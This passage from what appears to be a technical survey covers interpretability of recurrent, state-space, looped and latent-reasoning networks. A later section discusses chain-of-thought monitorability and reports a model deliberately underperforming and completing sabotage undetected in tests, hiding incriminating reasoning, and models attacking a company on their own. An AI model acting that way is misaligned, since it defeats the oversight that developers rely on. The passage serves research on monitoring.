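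The number of boxes is also a problem. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the method with $q = 2$ on larger networks, with at least $2^{50}$ boxes each. After 1,000 seconds, the method had not produced a complete automaton, and the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states.

Their own method starts with a single region containing all hidden states and splits it only when necessary. A learning algorithm called L\* has the network classify chosen strings and builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers. A second program traces how inputs move the hidden state between regions and compares this with the automaton. If the two conflict, the program runs the strings involved through the network. If the automaton is wrong, the program gives L\* a counterexample; otherwise the regions are too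 coarse, and it splits one.

For the parity network, L\* queries the empty string (even), 0 (even), 1 (odd), 10 (odd) and 11 (even), and from these answers it proposes the correct two-state automaton. The second program finds that the empty string and the string 1 lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. Because the network classifies the two strings differently, the program splits the region to separate their hidden states, (0, 0) and (1, 0). A boundary halfway between these points leaves (1, 1) on the same side as (1, 0), so the strings 1 and 11 conflict and the program makes a second split. After that, the regions and the automaton agree.

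Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on random languages, and in 36 cases the extraction recovered the language exactly. The method was also good at finding mistakes. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with perfect accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But it never produced a usable automaton for this network. After almost three minutes, L\* proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

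The method fails when a network's behaviour is complicated, but the failure is easy to see. It also needs a network with yes-or-no outputs and an alphabet small enough to try every symbol from every state. The method builds the final automaton from the network's outputs and uses the hidden states only to search for counterexamples, so agreement between the automaton and the hidden states doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network on every string.

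### Finding where the state comes to rest

An automaton suits a network whose hidden state jumps between a few clusters. For networks that represent smoothly varying quantities, researchers have used dynamical systems theory. Its central idea here is the fixed point, a hidden state that the network stays in as long as the input doesn't change. With a steady input of 0, the parity network has fixed points at (0, 0) and (1, 0), which represent "even" and "odd". The third state, (1, 1), moves to (0, 0) in one step.

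Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find such points by minimising the speed at which the state moves. For a network that updates in steps and has no input, this means searching for states $h$ where

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert f(h, 0) - h \rvert^2$$

is zero or very small. The search runs many times, from states that the network visits in normal use. Near each point it finds, a linear approximation can replace the network, and the eigenvalues of that approximation show in which directions a small disturbance grows, fades or persists.

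One of Sussillo and Barak's examples was a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. Starting from 600 states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three signs. Sixteen were saddles, which attract the state from every direction except one and push it away along that one. When they gradually raised the strength of a pulse from 0 to 1, the network's path came closer to a saddle and then crossed to a new memory, so the saddles mark the thresholds for changing a stored sign. The last two points had four unstable directions each and no obvious function.

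Exact fixed points do not always explain how a network stores information. One 100-unit network had to output the average of the last two pulses it received, which requires storing two numbers. It had only two fixed points, but it also had a two-dimensional sheet of points where the state moved too slowly to matter within a trial. The state's position on this sheet encoded the two numbers.

All these tasks were deliberately simple. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They studied the whole state at once rather than individual units, partly because earlier research suggested that interpretable units matter no more to a network's performance than other units.

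In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions captured about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. A search for fixed points, where the state comes to rest, found about 500 along a single curve, called a line attractor. The state's position on this curve acts as a running sentiment score. "Delicious" pushes the state towards one end, "mediocre" pushes it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it.

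The linear approximation shows how long the score lasts. Near a fixed point $h^*$, with $\Delta h = h - h^*$,

$$\Delta h_t = J^{\text{rec}} \Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} x_t,$$

where the two matrices describe how the next state responds to small changes in the previous state and in the input. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the effect of a word shrinks by a factor of $|\lambda|$ with every further word, which gives a time constant of $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had about 100. The average Yelp review is about 175 words long, so by the end, roughly 84% of the first word's effect remains in the slowest direction, but only 17% in the next two. The network forgets everything else sooner.

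The network mostly counts positive and negative words, and this counting accounts for nearly all of its accuracy. A classifier that ignores word order got 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM, and did slightly better than the LSTM on IMDB film reviews. The line attractor doesn't capture the effect of phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this effect with a toy language in which "not" reversed the next four words and "extremely" strengthened the next one. The trained GRU had the same line attractor, plus faster-fading directions that the paper associates with the two words.

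The linear approximation predicted each next state to within about 10%, but the errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised LSTM classified much worse than the real one. Maheswaranathan and colleagues didn't test whether moving the state along the line changes the classification. In this case it's hard to doubt that it would, because the line points in nearly the same direction as the weights that produce the classification.

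Similar lines appeared in four kinds of recurrent network and on three datasets, although one simple network also had an unstable oscillation. With more classes, the line becomes a figure with more dimensions. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a network that sorts text into $N$ classes typically has resting points that form a simplex with $N - 1$ dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes. A triangle is easy to plot, but 20 classes leave 19 dimensions to interpret.

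### Decoding a plan and changing it

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent agent that learned to play it well from rewards alone, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. It still solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, as if it were planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for a plan inside an agent of this type.

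The agent has three recurrent layers, and each keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The layers update three times per move, using the same weights across the board to combine each square's numbers with those of its neighbours. This layout helped Bush and colleagues read the state, because it led them to guess that information about a square would be stored at that square.

They labelled each square with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or with "never". A second set of labels gave the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. They took both sets from the rest of the game. For each set, they trained a linear probe using only the 32 numbers at one square. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, and adding the eight neighbouring squares barely helped.

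When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive updates, the routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra updates, the decoded routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

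To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the state at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also made edits with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type.

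| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect in the third layer is large. The first-layer result for boxes is weaker than it looks, because success with random vectors varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation of 14 points there and up to 38 elsewhere. The researchers also had to repeat the "never" edit at every step. Still, the plan has a known location and a clear meaning, and changing it changes the agent's behaviour over a whole level.

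Probes like these can only find what someone thought to label. If the guess about the squares had been wrong, the probes could have failed even if the agent had a plan. Probes also don't explain how the agent forms its plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly explained this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by studying the weights of a recurrent network trained on the same game.

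The network stores future moves in particular channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels. Each channel holds one number for every square on the board. The weights that connect these channels encode how each move changes a position. Applying them repeatedly extends a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. At obstacles, the network puts negative values into the channels. The same weights carry these values back along the path and erase its last few steps, which allows an alternative to replace them. This is a form of backtracking, and it would explain the abandoned routes that Bush and colleagues saw. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as only "partially" reverse-engineered.

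### State-space models

Much current work on recurrent language models concerns state-space models such as Mamba. Their update is linear, roughly $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, so analyzing them doesn't require the linear approximation that the sentiment networks needed. But $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the input, so a single set of time constants can't describe the memory. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that interpretability research still deals mostly with transformers. Whether compressing all earlier text into a fixed-size state makes a model's concepts cleaner or coarser is an open question.

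*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) gives one of the clearer readings of a recurrent network's hidden state so far. Its models learned to read a list of keys and values, then give the value that belongs to a queried key. With a vocabulary of $V$ words, a $V \times V$ table could record which value goes with which key. Mamba's state is a smaller $D \times N$ table, and looking at its individual units reveals no clear pattern. Projecting the state back onto the vocabulary, however, approximately recovers the full table. The researchers could read the state only because they had worked out which transformation to apply. They also found that an early layer shifts each key by one position, so that it lines up with the value that follows it, and that the model later compares the query with these shifted keys.

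Work on messier data has been less successful. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, trained a six-layer Mamba on about 21 years of daily stock market data. They used sparse autoencoders to express each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Earlier work had reported features that matched rising, falling and sideways markets. Roy and colleagues traced these matches to contaminated labels, and only a modest set of features remained after their controls.

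*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) intervened on Mamba's internal activations. The steered models consistently did better than the unmodified ones, so the activations it changed affect the output. But better scores are weak evidence about what those activations mean, since a change can help for reasons unrelated to the proposed interpretation. The paper's redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, did best, but it combines several changes that the paper doesn't test separately.

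### Why these states were readable

In each successful case, the task had a simple structure that the hidden state could represent. Parity requires two states, scoring a review's sentiment requires little more than a running total, a Sokoban plan can be mapped onto the squares of the board, and the answer to the recall task is a table of pairs.

A larger version of Mary's story might have four people, six rooms and three objects. Each person can be in any of the six rooms, and each object can be with any of the four people or lying in any of the six rooms, which makes $6^4 \times 10^3$, or about 1.3 million, possible situations. Extracting an automaton would be hopeless. Weiss and colleagues already had to set time limits because some networks would have produced more than 30,000 states. A line attractor wouldn't help either, because the story contains no quantity to add up. If the state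 had a known place for each person and object, seven small probes would be enough. A standard recurrent network has such places only if training happens to create them. The Sokoban agent has them by design, because its state was given the same grid as the board.

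## Reading looped and latent-reasoning language models

An ordinary language model is already recurrent in a limited way, because each token it writes goes back into the first layer. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that this feedback carries little information. One token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the last layer's vector contains thousands of numbers. Several recent designs widen this channel or bypass it, so that the model can carry intermediate results from step to step without writing them as tokens, as a classic recurrent network does.

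### Three ways to send a vector back

Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, sends vectors back while it is still working on a single token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Its first layers turn the input into vectors $e$. A block of four layers, $B$, then runs repeatedly on its own output,

$$h^{(i+1)} = B(h^{(i)}, e),$$

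and the last layers turn the final $h$ into scores for the next token. The block receives $e$ again on every loop, so the input stays available however long the model loops. Training used 32 loops on average, and the model can run with 64. It then writes a token as usual. Later tokens can draw on the results of the loops through attention, but those results can't go back to the first layer except as text.

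In Coconut, by Shibo Hao and colleagues, and CODI, by Zhenyi Shen and colleagues, the model reasons for a fixed number of steps without writing text. After an opening marker, it uses the last layer's vector at each position as the input at the next position. CODI first passes the vector through a small extra network. After the last step (the sixth, for example), a closing marker switches the model back to text, and it writes its answer.

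Coconut and CODI both rely on written solutions during training. A Coconut model starts out writing its steps, and training then replaces each written step in turn with a latent vector. CODI trains a writing mode and a latent mode together and trains their hidden states to match at one key token.

The full-bandwidth transformer keeps writing at every step, but feeds back the last layer's vector along with the token. Let $e_t$ be the vector for the token it has just written and $h_{t-1}$ the last layer's vector from the step before. The input to the first layer is then

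$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t),$$

where $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The token acts only as a gate, like the gates in an LSTM. If one entry of $W^H h_{t-1}$ is 4 and the token's gate for it is 0.5, the first layer receives 2. Wang and colleagues chose this lopsided form because they suspected that a model could learn to ignore the hidden state if they simply added the two vectors, although a small test of the simpler form showed no sign of this.

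The change adds less than 1% extra computation per token. Models with 1 billion parameters did about as well as ordinary ones trained on 1.5 times as much text. They also often wrote shorter solutions, as one would expect if some of the reasoning moves from the text into the vectors.

### Why total depth can stay the same while opaque depth grows

Wang and colleagues correctly note that their feedback adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text, but opaque serial depth can still increase greatly.

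When an ordinary 30-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, the longest path runs through all 30 layers for each token, for a total of 30,000 layers. Feeding back the hidden state doesn't change this total, because each step still runs 30 layers and the vector arrives together with the token. But in the ordinary model, every return to the first layer goes through a readable token, so the longest opaque path has 30 layers. In the full-bandwidth model, the hidden state is passed along beside the token, so a path can run through all 1,000 steps without going through a readable value, even though every token can still be read.

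The table compares the designs for the same 30-layer model, counting only layers.

| Design | What goes back | Where it enters | Longest opaque path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | Written token | First layer, next position | 30 |
| Looped, all layers run 4 times | Hidden states | First layer, same position | 120 |
| Coconut, 6 latent vectors | Last hidden state | First layer, next position | 210 |
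| Full-bandwidth, 1,000 tokens | Last hidden state and written token | First layer, next position | 30,000 |

The last figure is the maximum the architecture allows, and the trained model may use far less. Training on the exact recurrence would require processing the tokens one at a time, so Wang and colleagues approximated it in passes. The first is an ordinary forward pass. Each later pass reruns all the layers at every position at once, giving each position its left neighbour's vector from the previous pass. After three passes, information has gone through the full stack of layers at most three times without passing through text.

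After three passes, further passes barely changed the hidden states or the model's prediction error. In the example, a path of 90 layers would reproduce almost everything that the path of 30,000 layers computes. The model seems to make little use of its long opaque path on ordinary text, but a model trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks might learn to use more of it.

### Decoding Coconut and CODI

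It makes sense to check whether a model needs a latent vector before trying to read it. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) ran this check on Coconut and CODI versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. They used arithmetic word problems from GSM8k-Aug and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. In the puzzles, the model must decide whether something belongs to a category, given a list of statements about which categories belong to which.

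Each model had six latent vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the closing marker early, after zero to five vectors, and compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six. On the logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any of the vectors to reach their final answer. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it.

This is surprising, because latent reasoning had seemed to help a lot with these puzzles. On ProsQA, the Coconut version of GPT-2 got 98.0% right, compared with 76.0% for a version trained to answer immediately. But the Coconut version had also learned from worked solutions, which the other had never seen. To separate the two effects, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, with latent vectors, or with written steps. On the logic puzzles, immediate and latent answers were equally accurate for Coconut and within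 0.4 percentage points of each other for CODI, so almost all of the apparent benefit had come from the training.

The result also casts doubt on Hao and colleagues' earlier suggestion that Coconut explores several branches of a puzzle at once, which they based on the probabilities its latent vectors gave to different branches. If the model is just as accurate without those vectors, a search in them can't explain its accuracy. The model may still do some kind of search, for instance while it processes the question.

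On arithmetic, the models did need some of their vectors, and the logit lens showed recognisable steps. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top token was 30 (10 × 3) for one of Coconut's vectors, 40 (5 × 8) for a later one and 70 (30 + 40) for the last.

To test how common this is, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that works backwards from the final answer of a correct solution. At each step, it looks for the required numbers among the top ten tokens of earlier vectors. It counts a solution as found only if every step is present. When numbers from the question also counted as available, the program found a correct solution for 93% of the right answers from Coconut on GPT-2, and for 65% to 71% of those from the other three models. When it looked for solutions borrowed from other problems, even the best of five matched in only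 2% to 8% of cases.

The figures depend heavily on including the numbers from the question. Without them, the rate falls to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and to between 8% and 17% for the others. Most of the models store intermediate results such as 30 and 40, but not the 10, 3, 5 and 8 that produced them, and the signs for multiplication and addition rarely appear. Someone who already knows the solution can recognise it, but anyone else would have to work out how the numbers are related.

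Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to read the vectors without using a known solution. They took the top number at each vector and listed the calculations that could have produced it from the numbers available. They then checked each candidate step three times by changing the question. For example, if 30 stands for 10 × 3, changing 3 crosswords to 4 should turn it into 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a complete solution for 93% of right answers when each step had to pass at least one check, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower, so failing to find a solution is some evidence that the answer is wrong.

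These are good results for a simple method, but the conditions were favourable. The second test used 460 problems whose numbers were all different and each fitted into one token. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model lowered the success rate by up to 49 points, although CODI's rate changed by no more than 8. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that training on written solutions may explain why the vectors are readable, and they warn that the method may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Neither search alters a latent vector, so neither can prove that the model's answer depends on the numbers the search finds.

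It is also unclear how much the latent vectors help with arithmetic. In the models that could answer in several ways, latent reasoning beat immediate answers by 5.9 points in one case and 0.9 in another, and did slightly worse in the other two. A model may come to depend on steps in its latent vectors even though different training could have let it reach the answer about as often without them.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They trained a linear map from latent vectors to the hidden states of a model that writes out its reasoning, and found a close match. They conclude that the vectors are faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning steps. Yet when they removed every latent vector, only 10.7% of the answers changed. The close match shows that the vectors contain the information, but the model usually reached the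 same answer without it.

### Looking inside the loops

Huginn was trained on ordinary text, with no worked solutions to supervise its loops. Wenquan Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave it arithmetic problems and tracked the ranks of the intermediate and final results across loops. They saw little sign of an orderly series of steps, and their readings depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method.

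Hugh Blayney and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied how the vectors move rather than what they mean. They found that each layer in the loop can settle into its own fixed point, after which every further loop repeats the same cycle of vectors. The early loops are then the ones to examine when trying to read the model.

*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) describes an even more opaque case, in which a looped model with 30 million parameters learned 2,000 invented facts about 200 entities and answered questions that chained up to ten of those facts together. The logit lens never revealed the entities in the middle of a chain, at any loop or stage of training. The answer, however, appeared suddenly, when the gap between the two highest scores jumped by about 6 to 8 points within one loop, many times its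 usual change. The model typically reached the answer on the first loop for questions with one link and on the fourth for questions with ten, so it must often get through several links in a single loop.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (September 2026), Liang, Jin and Pan found both readable and unreadable loops. They trained small looped transformers on problems with a starting value and a list of operations. The models learned only from final answers, but the researchers knew the correct value after every operation and could look for it. In one task, the values were entities in an invented network of relationships. The training problems had up to 11 operations, and the models could also solve longer ones.

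The two designs in the study store their intermediate results in different places. The first runs one loop per input token and adds the input again at each loop. It keeps the current entity at the position where the answer will appear, and on problems with up to 15 tokens, the logit lens decoded that entity correctly after every loop. The second design receives the input only once, and its number of loops doesn't depend on the length of the problem. Each entity appears at the position of the operation that produces it and often fades after a few more loops, so reading only the answer position would miss nearly all of the steps.

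In a second task, each operation multiplies the current value by a given number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 50, some models correctly answered problems longer than any in training, although most of the intermediate values were hard or impossible to read. In the design with one loop per token, the values became clear mainly near the end.

This may be because a step modulo 50 can turn different values into the same one. Suppose the next step multiplies by 10 and adds 1. A current value of 7 gives 71 and a value of 12 gives 121, and both leave a remainder of 21 when divided by 50. After that, it makes no difference whether the value was 7 or 12, so a model can answer correctly without distinguishing them. With a prime modulus such as 11, any multiplier that isn't a multiple of 11 keeps different values different. The model that succeeded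 with modulus 11 had a much more complete set of readable values. However, both designs failed on longer problems with the other prime moduli, so the shortcut also seems to make the task easier to learn.

In the design that spreads its steps over several positions, Liang and colleagues compared a newly computed entity with the same entity after additional loops. The older version was still readable with the logit lens 96.9% of the time, but the score for the next step fell from 0.650 with the new version to 0.038 with the older one. The logit lens can therefore show a correct value that the model can hardly use any more.

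These results are compatible because a step can be unreadable for several reasons. The task may not require the step, as with the logic puzzles and the modulus of 50. The step may be present at a position or loop where nobody looked. It may also be stored in a form that the output layer can't decode, just as Mamba's table of keys and values became visible only after the right transformation. Training on written solutions seems to encourage a form that the output layer can decode, although Liang and colleagues' models show that such training isn't always necessary.

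Lam-Muir's result is the hardest to reconcile with the others, since the model answered questions much like the entity questions in Liang and colleagues' study. Lam-Muir mentions a study of two-link questions in which the middle entity was readable and attributes the difference to training. So failing to read intermediate steps in Huginn or Lam-Muir's model doesn't prove that they are absent, but an engineer can't count on finding them with the logit lens just because a model loops.

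### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a few days after the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model was a looped transformer. Kahn (2026) collected reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company had apparently crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He recalled that in July, OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and that investigators had relied on the models' written reasoning to work out what happened.

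A looped transformer can write a long chain of thought, running several loops before each token, and OpenAI monitors Astra's chain of thought. Kahn describes the final answer as the only text that a looped transformer produces, but the design doesn't require this. The important question for inspection is how much the model can work out before it has to write something down.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was replying to this report when he said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He called the reporting confused and said he wanted to prevent it from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

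If the depth figure is right, it removes much of the concern about Astra as released. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a model with 32 layers run twice is no harder to monitor than one with 64 layers run once. Arike, who wrote it, adds that the looped version may be slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same weights limits what it can compute.

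But the number of loops, unlike the number of layers, can change after training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for the number of loops that OpenAI had set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could easily run the model with far more loops, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the design made it natural to use many more in future models. Adding loops after training is possible in principle, since Huginn can run with twice the average number it used in training. However, Ouro, a later looped model, uses only four, so more loops may not always be worth the extra computation. Arike found the depth figure reassuring and worried mainly about later models.

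Many of the experts Kahn spoke to also worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Redwood Research's disclosure proposal would be one basis for such a standard. It would have outsiders verify what companies report, and it also covers unwritten communication between copies of a model.

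OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor in tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may mostly concern tasks that require less reasoning. It also reports that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

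These results don't show whether the loops are the cause, because Astra's training also differs from Sol's. Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons. He says models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, which puts pressure on the reasoning too. He adds that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning process, and that better pretraining makes them "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

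OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) partly supports both sides. It uses two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Unwritten reasoning improved with some changes in architecture and when the base model had lower perplexity, meaning that it predicted text better. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more capable.

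So Pachocki was right that the problem doesn't depend on looping. Developers who make a model better at predicting text should expect it to need less written reasoning, even at the same depth. The study also gives the critics some support because it shows that architecture can contribute, but limiting depth would address only part of the problem.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. In a forum post from 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly linked and argues that architectural changes such as looping can add to the effect. draganover asks every leading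 company to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can complete without writing out their reasoning.

Pachocki hopes to make up for some of the loss by training monitors that can read a network's internal states along with its text. Such a monitor could learn its own way of decoding those states instead of relying on the output layer, which failed on Lam-Muir's model. It would still need examples in which someone knows what the model was computing. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had the worked solutions to arithmetic problems, and Liang and colleagues had the correct value after every operation, but no such record exists for most of what a model like Astra does.

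## Reading and supervising an external memory

An external memory provides a partial record of a network's intermediate computation without any labelling. The memory is a table of vectors, and the weights for each read show which rows, or "slots", the network used. These weights are more informative if we also know what the slots contain.

### Looking something up

A memory network scores each slot by multiplying the slot's vector and the query entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax then turns the scores $s_i$ into weights,

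$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

which the network uses to add up the slots' vectors. Because every slot contributes a little, a small change in the query shifts all the weights, and gradient descent can work out which shift would have improved the answer. If the network simply picked the slot with the highest score, a small change in the query would usually leave the choice the same, and training would have nothing to go on.

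Suppose Mary's story has a third sentence, *John went to the kitchen*. Each sentence has one vector to compare with the query and another to return, as in the network that Sukhbaatar and colleagues built. The numbers below are invented, and each vector entry stands for one word.

| Sentence | Compared with the query | Returned | Weight, first read | Weight, second read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
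| Mary picked up the ball | 4 ball, 1 Mary | −1 ball, +1 Mary | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Mary went to the garden | 4 Mary | +1 garden | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| John went to the kitchen | 4 John | +1 kitchen | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The question "Where is the ball?" gives a query with 1 for "ball" and 0 for everything else. The scores are 4, 0 and 0, and since $e^4$ is about 54.6, the first sentence gets 54.6/56.6 of the weight. The network adds what it read to the query, which now contains 0.96 for "Mary", 0.04 for "ball", and 0.02 each for "garden" and "kitchen". The scores are now about 1.1, 3.9 and 0, so the second read puts most of its weight on the garden sentence. The query ends up with 0.94 for "garden" and 0.04 for "kitchen", and an output layer that compares the rooms answers "garden".

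Between the two reads, the link from the ball to Mary is visible in the query, but only because each entry here has a name. In a trained network, only the weights in the last two columns would be as easy to read.

The example also leaves out time. If Mary had gone to the kitchen before the garden, both sentences would match "Mary" equally well. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore add to each sentence a learned vector that encodes its distance from the question. In one of their stories, John goes to the bedroom and then to the bathroom. When asked where John is, the network splits its weight between the bedroom (0.37) and the bathroom (0.60) on the first read, then puts 0.98 on the bathroom on the second. In another story, the question is what colour Greg is, and the network's three reads put the most weight on "Greg is a frog" (0.76), "Brian is a frog" (0.98) and "Brian is yellow" (1.00).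 A person would probably give the same three sentences to explain the answer "yellow".

### What the supporting-fact labels bought

Weston and colleagues' earlier memory network picked one sentence at a time. It chose the sentence that best matched the question, then the one that best matched the question and the first chosen sentence together, and finally ranked the possible answers. Errors in the answer couldn't train these choices, so Weston and colleagues trained each one directly, using the bAbI labels that mark the supporting sentences. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the hard choice with a softmax and trained on answers alone.

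The table gives the average error over all 20 bAbI tasks, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues report it.

| Network | Trained on | 1,000 problems per task | 10,000 problems per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory network, hard choice | Answers and supporting sentences | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Memory network, softmax | Answers | 12.4% | 4.2% |
| Memory network, hard choice | Answers and guessed supporting sentences | 40.2% | 39.2% |
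| LSTM | Answers | 51.3% | 36.4% |

The third row is the nearest thing to a controlled test of the labels. It uses a version of the first network, but a rule based on shared words guesses which sentences matter. Error rises from 6.7% to 40.2%, and ten times as much data barely helps. A network that makes hard choices therefore needs the labels badly. With a softmax, going without them costs 5.7 percentage points on the small training set and one point on the large one. (The 4.2% comes from a larger model with an extra nonlinear step. At the original size, the best result was 6.6%.)

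Across all the tasks, as on the two-fact stories, the labels mainly reduce the amount of training data needed. With labels, 500 problems were enough for 95% accuracy on questions that need two or three supporting facts. Without them, the best network got 21.9% of the three-fact questions wrong after training on 1,000 problems and 2.1% wrong after training on 10,000. Labels may also make training more reliable. Training on answers alone sometimes failed badly because of an unlucky random initialization, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each network ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

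Labels couldn't make up for a network that was too simple for the task. In one bAbI task, which requires finding the route between two rooms, the labelled network got 64% of the questions wrong when trained on 1,000 problems and 32% when trained on 10,000. Weston and colleagues concluded that the task seemed to need a built-in search procedure. The larger softmax network later reduced the error to 2.3% without labels or a search procedure, which suggests that the labelled network had lacked the necessary nonlinearity.

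This kind of label identifies a sentence but does not supervise the query between reads. Weston and colleagues also concede that such labels are rarely realistic outside a simulated world that generates them automatically.

Without labels, training doesn't require the weights to fall on the sentences a person would choose. Sukhbaatar and colleagues print stories in which they do, but don't report how often this happens. When they trained the same kind of network to predict the next word of ordinary text, some reads concentrated on the latest words and others spread across the whole memory. Those weights are as visible as the ones for Greg the frog, but no one could follow them as an argument.

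### Do the weights explain the answer?

Weights like these, usually called attention weights, soon spread to many other language networks, and people often presented them as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on networks where an LSTM reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, and the network then takes a weighted sum of the vectors. They argued that if the weights explain the output, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed. Different weights should also lead to a different output.

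The first test compared two rankings of the words, one by attention weight and one by a gradient-based measure of importance, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On the first three bAbI tasks, agreement was weak, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.30. It rose to 0.66, 0.84 and 0.76 when a simple layer that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM.

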